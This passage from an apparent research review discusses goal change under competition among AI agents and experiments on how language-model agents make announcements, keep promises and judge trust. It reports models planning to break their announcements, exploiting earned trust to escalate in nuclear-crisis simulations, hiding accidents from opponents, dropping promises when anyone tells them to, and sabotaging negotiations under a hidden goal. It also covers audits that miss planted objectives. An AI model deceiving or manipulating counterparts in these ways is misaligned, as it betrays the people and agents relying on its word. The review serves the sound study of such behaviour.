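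Each change to an agent's goals can still serve its original goal, since an agent that puts only 1% weight on making paperclips will make more of them than one that has died. Miller and colleagues compare this with a puzzle for game theory students, in which a wizard offers to free a starving city's people from hunger, but only the 70% who injure themselves most. Nearly everyone ends up close to death, because if the people he freed were much better off than the rest, some of the rest would have injured themselves more to take their places.

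### Testing the assumptions

This result depends mostly on the assumption that a slight disadvantage is fatal. If the average agent earned 130 units and still needed only 100, an agent could put 60 percentage points less weight on influencing others than the average agent does and still survive. Even if its rivals put all their weight on influence, it could keep 60% for its original goal. With a surplus of 5 units instead of 30, it could keep only 10%.

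Whether there is a surplus depends on how scarce resources are. Software is easy to copy, so successful agents might multiply until each had barely enough resources. But if resources grew faster than the number of agents, or if owners limited copying, competition would ease. An agent with only a few rivals might change its goal somewhat without having to abandon it.

Current AI agents do not have equal technology. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* tested more than 30 language models in over 5,000 negotiation games and found that more capable agents extracted more from weaker ones, although greater capability also increased the total gains. An agent with such an advantage could keep more of its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that technology might eventually become equal if there is a limit to useful knowledge and every agent reaches it.

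They also doubt that agents would always fail to cooperate. Agents could agree to cap the weight they put on influencing others, which would protect what remained of their original goals. Each would be tempted to cheat, but cheating is hard to hide because a change of goal brings an advantage only if someone sees it. An agent could still show the change to one partner and hide it from the rest, but it would gain much less. In the example above, moving from 50% to 60% gains an agent 5 units when all its partners can see the change, but only about 0.05 if it deals equally with 100 partners and shows just one.

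An agreement may be easier to reach before the agents know who would win without one. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a possible deal in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources while neither knows which would dominate. AI agents facing similar uncertainty might accept a cap on goal changes that a clear favourite would reject.

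The argument also holds only if each increase in cooperative weight keeps bringing more resources. In the promise game, Alice treats an agent with a cooperative weight of 0.7 exactly like one with 0.99, so the agent gains nothing by going above 0.7. Larger temptations would require larger weights, and agents competing for the same ally might gain from being slightly more loyal than their rivals, but only if the ally could detect the difference. Current audits can miss a hidden objective altogether, and if the race depended on allies distinguishing a weight of 0.97 from 0.98, it would stop long before agents gave up all of their own goals.

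### Whether all agents would end up with the same goal

If one goal were best for gaining resources and all four assumptions held, every surviving agent would have a goal close to that one. Miller and colleagues call this only a possibility and give several reasons why it might not happen.

Different places could favour different goals, though agents might then share one broader rule for choosing a goal to suit each place. Convergence could also reduce the competition that caused it, because agents that came to value the same things would find it easier to cooperate. Sharing a goal wouldn't help them cooperate if it were something like "maximise my own resources", which would set them against each other.

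The best goal can also depend on other agents' goals. Miller and colleagues describe a population of aggressive and passive agents. An aggressive agent does best against a passive one, but two aggressive agents waste resources by fighting. The $100 split has the same structure, and its population settles at 60% bound agents and 40% flexible ones. The agents could still have identical goals if each bound itself with a probability of 0.6.

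Some evidence suggests that aggressive bargaining can be profitable even when some offers fail. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents. The statistical agents gained most by making aggressive offers, although other players often rejected them. But a player whose offer is rejected can usually make another, whereas an agent whose goal rules out anything below $80 can't settle for less.

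An original goal may also survive in small amounts. When the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers merge their goals, the total weight on paperclips across the two agents stays the same. Miller and colleagues call this "conservation of preferences" and note that it works against their prediction that agents will give up their goals. The penalty described earlier, for changes that harm a past goal, could also protect the weight on paperclips. Under the harshest version of their assumptions, though, an agent with this penalty survives only if each further concession leads to more paperclips than its death would.

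### What a signal is worth when everyone sends it

Once all agents display the same cooperative weight, Alice can't use it to choose among them. She can still safely play Nice with any of them if nobody can fake the weight, but if all the selfish agents fake it, she learns nothing from seeing it.

A display of toughness can also remain accurate after it stops being useful. When 60% of agents are bound to $80, a flexible agent that can see which ones are bound averages $32. If it couldn't see, it would average $20, whether it always asked for $50 or always settled for $20, so seeing the display is worth $12 to it. If every other agent were bound, it could settle for $20 without looking, and the display would be worth nothing.

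## How language-model agents signal intentions and decide whom to trust

In the promise game, Alice should in theory ignore a promise from an agent that would gain by breaking it. Language-model agents might behave differently. They learn from human writing, in which people often keep promises to their own disadvantage, so they might keep promises they could profitably break, or trust promises they should doubt. Researchers have tested this by letting agents announce their plans, act, and judge one another.

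### Announcements and promises

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models in six games of ten rounds each. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The private plan helps distinguish lying from a change of mind. When agents broke their announcements, they had mostly planned to do so from the start, and in the conditions with the most deception this was true more than 90% of the time.

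No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another, so Alice may learn little from its record in one kind of deal about how it will act in another. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk. When the two kinds played together, their payoffs differed from the first round through the tenth.

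*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses six games that agents play only once, so they gain nothing by protecting a reputation. It concludes that leading models easily break public promises for their own benefit. However, the experimenters assigned these promises to the models. The paper argues that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but a model that writes its own promise might choose one it means to keep.

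A sincere promise can still be worthless. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things they have no means of doing, such as responding to a future event when they may no longer be running. If Alice relies on a promise and the agent breaks it, she loses 2 whether the agent cheated or had stopped running.

An agent may also drop a promise because the wrong person tells it to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) used scripted workplace chats to test whether agents follow the rule that only the person owed a promise can cancel it. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. A competitor could therefore stop such an agent from paying someone it had promised to pay just by sending it a message. The paper proposes giving agents the rule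 and having them keep a record of their promises.

In these four studies the signal was a stated intention, which can affect the receiver even when nothing makes it credible. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), agents sent each other only numbers, and receivers' choices depended on those numbers but not on random ones presented in the same way. This shows that receivers responded to the messages, but it doesn't show that they learned anything true about the sender. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) leaves open whether such effects come from a message's strategic content, the presence of any text, or knowing who sent it.

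### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only their descriptions. Both sides moved at once. Each could see what the other had signalled and done over the previous five turns, and remembered major betrayals for longer.

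According to one part of the paper, a model saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action, but another part describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn. If the first account is right, a signal couldn't warn anyone about the current move and could generally only build or damage the sender's record. The exception was a conditional threat, such as a threat to retaliate against any further attack, which could still affect the opponent's next move. The models therefore signalled intentions and judged each other largely on past records, and they had no way to show their goals.

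Payne counted a signal and an action as matching if they were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Opponents' rating "highly credible" | Opponents' rating "not credible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% | 21% |

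The ratings fit the match rates fairly well, but the averages don't show how much Claude's behaviour changed as a crisis worsened. Payne gives this breakdown only for Claude.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched signal | Went further | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 (up to moving nuclear weapons forward) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| 200–500 (from a nuclear test to limited nuclear use) | 27% | 70% | 3% |
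| Above 500 (larger nuclear attacks and threats) | 40% | 60% | 0% |

In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) thinks Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later, and reports that opponents failed to adapt even though they could see the pattern. An opponent that relied on Claude's overall match rate of 72% in a nuclear crisis would have trusted it far too much. Claude's private reasoning supports Payne's interpretation in one case, where it wrote that its opponent expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

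However, some of the pattern could arise without any plan to deceive. If Payne used the same 50-point rule for the breakdown, a signal of artillery exchanges followed by all-out conventional war counts as a match because the lower options are close together, but a difference of one step between most of the higher options counts as a mismatch because they are at least 100 points apart. Payne also sorted the turns by action. An agent's most aggressive actions would usually go further than its signals even if the two were unrelated, because most of the other options are milder.

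GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it promised and showed restraint, and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six of eight. In one of the games with a deadline, against Gemini, it showed restraint for 18 turns, sometimes threatening more than it carried out. On turn 19 it signalled and chose a set of tactical nuclear strikes, which a random accident built into the game escalated to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation, whether or not it meant to. But its signal on that turn matched its choice. Gemini relied on its record from earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover by other means.

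Opponents adjusted their ratings somewhat, judging GPT-5.2's resolve (its willingness to follow through on its stated aims) highly credible 43% of the time without deadlines and 67% of the time with them.

### How often threats led to restraint

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of the models' 285 explicit conditional threats (77 threats) and 25% of their 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes nuclear signalling. After the actual use of nuclear weapons, the rate was 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. De-escalation only meant less aggression. The models used none of the eight options for giving ground, and the mildest thing they did was return their forces to their starting positions.

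These rates don't show that threats failed, because the paper gives no comparable rate for turns without a threat. The threats probably helped if opponents would otherwise have de-escalated 15% of the time, but probably backfired if that rate would have been 35%. The comparison would also need to account for timing, because models may have made most of their threats when the opponent was already escalating.

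GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them. Claude made 34 and followed through more often. Opponents noted this difference in their written assessments, but they de-escalated at almost the same rate after threats from either model, 27% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Claude. Claude's better record therefore seems to have affected opponents' assessments more than their actions.

Payne also concludes that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude rated each other as credible, crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so it is safer to conclude that the effect of credibility depends on what each side expects the other to do.

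On 46 turns, a random accident made a model's action more severe than the one it had chosen. Only that model was told about the accident. The experimenters prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. An explanation might not have helped much, since a deliberate attacker could also claim an accident.

### Whether the rules produced the escalation

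*Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post drafted with help from a language model, argues that the models were only following the rules of a zero-sum game in which territory decided the winner and peacemaking earned nothing. The game's rules largely support this. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, so a model that de-escalated alone lost territory. Some prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the prompt said that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, it said that backing down would lead allies to defect.

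Under one rule, a threat of strategic nuclear attack gained less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. This may partly explain Payne's finding that the few successful threats came from models that had already shown they would act.

Payne answers a related objection, that the models imitated history because the leaders and arsenals were modelled on the Cold War. Payne replies that a familiar setting lets models draw on relevant knowledge, that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently with the same background. The paper doesn't answer the objection about scoring. A scoring rule that rewards escalation might explain why all the models escalated, which the differences between them don't explain.

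The objection therefore applies most to overall levels of aggression, such as the 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), and less to differences between models that played by the same rules. Even those differences come from only 21 games, which Payne acknowledges is too few for firm statistics on every finding.

### Cooperation under different instructions

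Agents cooperated much more in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), which studied games where both sides could gain. In one game, two agents running Gemini Pro each chose how many units to produce, and earned 15 minus their combined output on each unit. If both behave selfishly, each produces 5 units and earns 25, but each would earn about 28.1 if both produced 3.75.

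The agents each began by producing 5 units. In the second round one of them cut its output to 4, which lowered its own payoff to 24 and raised the other's to 30. By the fifth round both were producing 3.75. The experimenters then made the other side overproduce, and the agent retaliated by returning to 5. When the other side cut its output to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75.

The first cut was a costly signal of an intention to cooperate. A selfish agent could also have made that cut, because it would give up 1 in that round and could expect to gain about 3.1 in each later round if its partner followed.

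Yao and colleagues model the agents as if each maximised its own payoff plus θ times the other's, minus a penalty for differences in output, weighted by γ. By their calculation, the first agent's θ rose from 0 to 0.4 when it made the first cut and reached 1 by the fifth round. The agents neither chose nor revealed θ. The researchers inferred it from behaviour, and other values can fit the same behaviour. For example, they infer a θ of 0 and a γ of 1 after the betrayal, but by their formula a θ of 0.1 and a γ of 1.9 would have produced the same output.

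The agents' behavior at the end of the game suggests that they didn't value each other's payoffs for their own sake. The inferred θ fell to 0.6 in the ninth round and to 0 in the last, when there was no future cooperation left to protect. In the promise game the agent pays last, so an agent that behaved this way would keep Alice's reward for itself.

The agents' behavior also depended on their instructions. Those told to consider only the current round played selfishly. In the second game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, those prompted to cooperate were told that lower bids would benefit everyone, that a low bid could serve as a signal, and that they should punish exploitation. Their cooperation and punishment are therefore partly evidence that the model follows instructions.

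Models given the same task differ in how they treat cheats. Payne describes earlier tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, run with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models judged opponents by their past moves. Gemini exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even when this badly hurt their results. In Diplomacy, a board game in which players signal intentions, negotiate alliances and often betray them, a system that combined a language model with strategic planning reached human-level play in 2022. Payne notes that research on the game also found a worrying tendency to deceive.

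### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn from a partner's record and use what they learn. Five agents negotiated five issues in a project, such as its budget and location, and a deal needed four votes. One agent wanted every negotiation to fail and disguised its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. Each group played 20 games, and every game had a deal that all four honest agents could accept.

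After each game, every agent gave each of the others a private trust score between 0 and 1, starting from 0.5. These scores were the only information that carried over to the next game. The researchers compared three ways of producing them:

- **Counting.** The agent reports good and bad behaviour, and a formula sets the score at (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), with older evidence counting for less. Three good observations and one bad one give about 0.67.
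- **A fixed rubric.** The agent rates others on five measures, such as how often they cast the deciding vote against a deal.
- **Free judgment.** The agent picks its own criteria.

With the second and third methods, the new score was 70% of the old score plus 30% of the rating for the latest game. An agent with a score of 0.5 that earned a rating of 0.2 would fall to 0.41.

The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game of the main setting, agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Free judgment worked best for Gemini and the rubric for Grok. Counting ranked second for both models but was the most consistent, at about 90–95%. As the saboteur, Grok avoided detection better than Gemini did.

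Accurate scores made little difference to the results. The table shows how often games ended in a deal when agents scored each other by free judgment. Hard bargainers were honest agents instructed to hold out for better terms.

| Honest agents | Model | No scores | Scores only | Scores and advice on using them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard bargainers, two others | Gemini | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
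| Two hard bargainers, two others | Grok | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| One hard bargainer, three others | Gemini | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| One hard bargainer, three others | Grok | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

Scores alone brought no statistically significant improvement for either model with any of the three methods. Sarker and colleagues call the agreement lost by using trust badly the *trust–agreement gap*. To measure part of it, they took scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents that had the advice. In games with one hard bargainer, this raised the share that ended in a deal by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. Advice combined with random scores, or with every score fixed at 0.5, brought no significant improvement, so the agents needed both accurate scores and advice on using them.

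The voting rule explains many of the failures. Since the saboteur usually voted no, a deal needed the support of every honest agent, but one of them often held out for better terms. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of the failed games between Gemini agents that had scores. The agent holding out had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was therefore decisive.

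Alice could have the same problem in the promise game. If she correctly estimates the agent's chance of paying at 0.8 but plays Mean anyway, the agent gains nothing from changing its goal.

The agents in this study judged the saboteur by its past record, which was a good guide to what it would do next because it had the same hidden goal in all 20 games. A saboteur that cooperated for ten games before turning on its partners would be a harder test. Sarker and colleagues list adaptive adversaries as future work.

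### What an experiment with actual goals would need

None of these experiments let an agent choose how much weight its goal gives to others and then reveal that weight. The surrogate-goal experiment gave models an added goal but no rival to convince. In the code-reading experiments, agents showed each other their strategies. The audits looked for objectives that researchers had planted.

The promise game would suit such an experiment, with a new partner for every deal so that agents can't rely on reputation. It would need several things:

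1. **Weights that control behaviour.** The experimenters would train or instruct agents to have particular weights, then check their choices across many payoffs. An agent with a weight of 0.5 should pay Alice when paying costs it 2 and gives her 8, but not when paying costs it 4 and gives her 6.
2. **A choice of weight.** Each agent would begin with a selfish goal and choose a weight before meeting its partner. The experimenters would judge the result by the selfish goal, to see whether the change had paid.
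3. **Different kinds of display.** Some partners would see the actual weight, some would see only the agent's claim about it, and some would see nothing. If partners respond to evidence and not just to words, only the first group should become more trusting.
4. **A chance to revert.** Some agents could secretly restore the selfish goal after the partner had moved, and partners would know whether this was possible.
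5. **Separate measures of belief and action.** Partners would state how likely they thought payment was before choosing Nice or Mean. This would distinguish a partner that misread the goal from one that read it correctly and ignored it.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents can send messages and repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as either attacks, so it can't test punitive weights, because the victim can't retaliate on a later turn. An experiment on punitive weights would have to let the victim retaliate, at some loss to itself. It would also have to let agents harm peaceful rivals, to check that the weight applied only to attackers.
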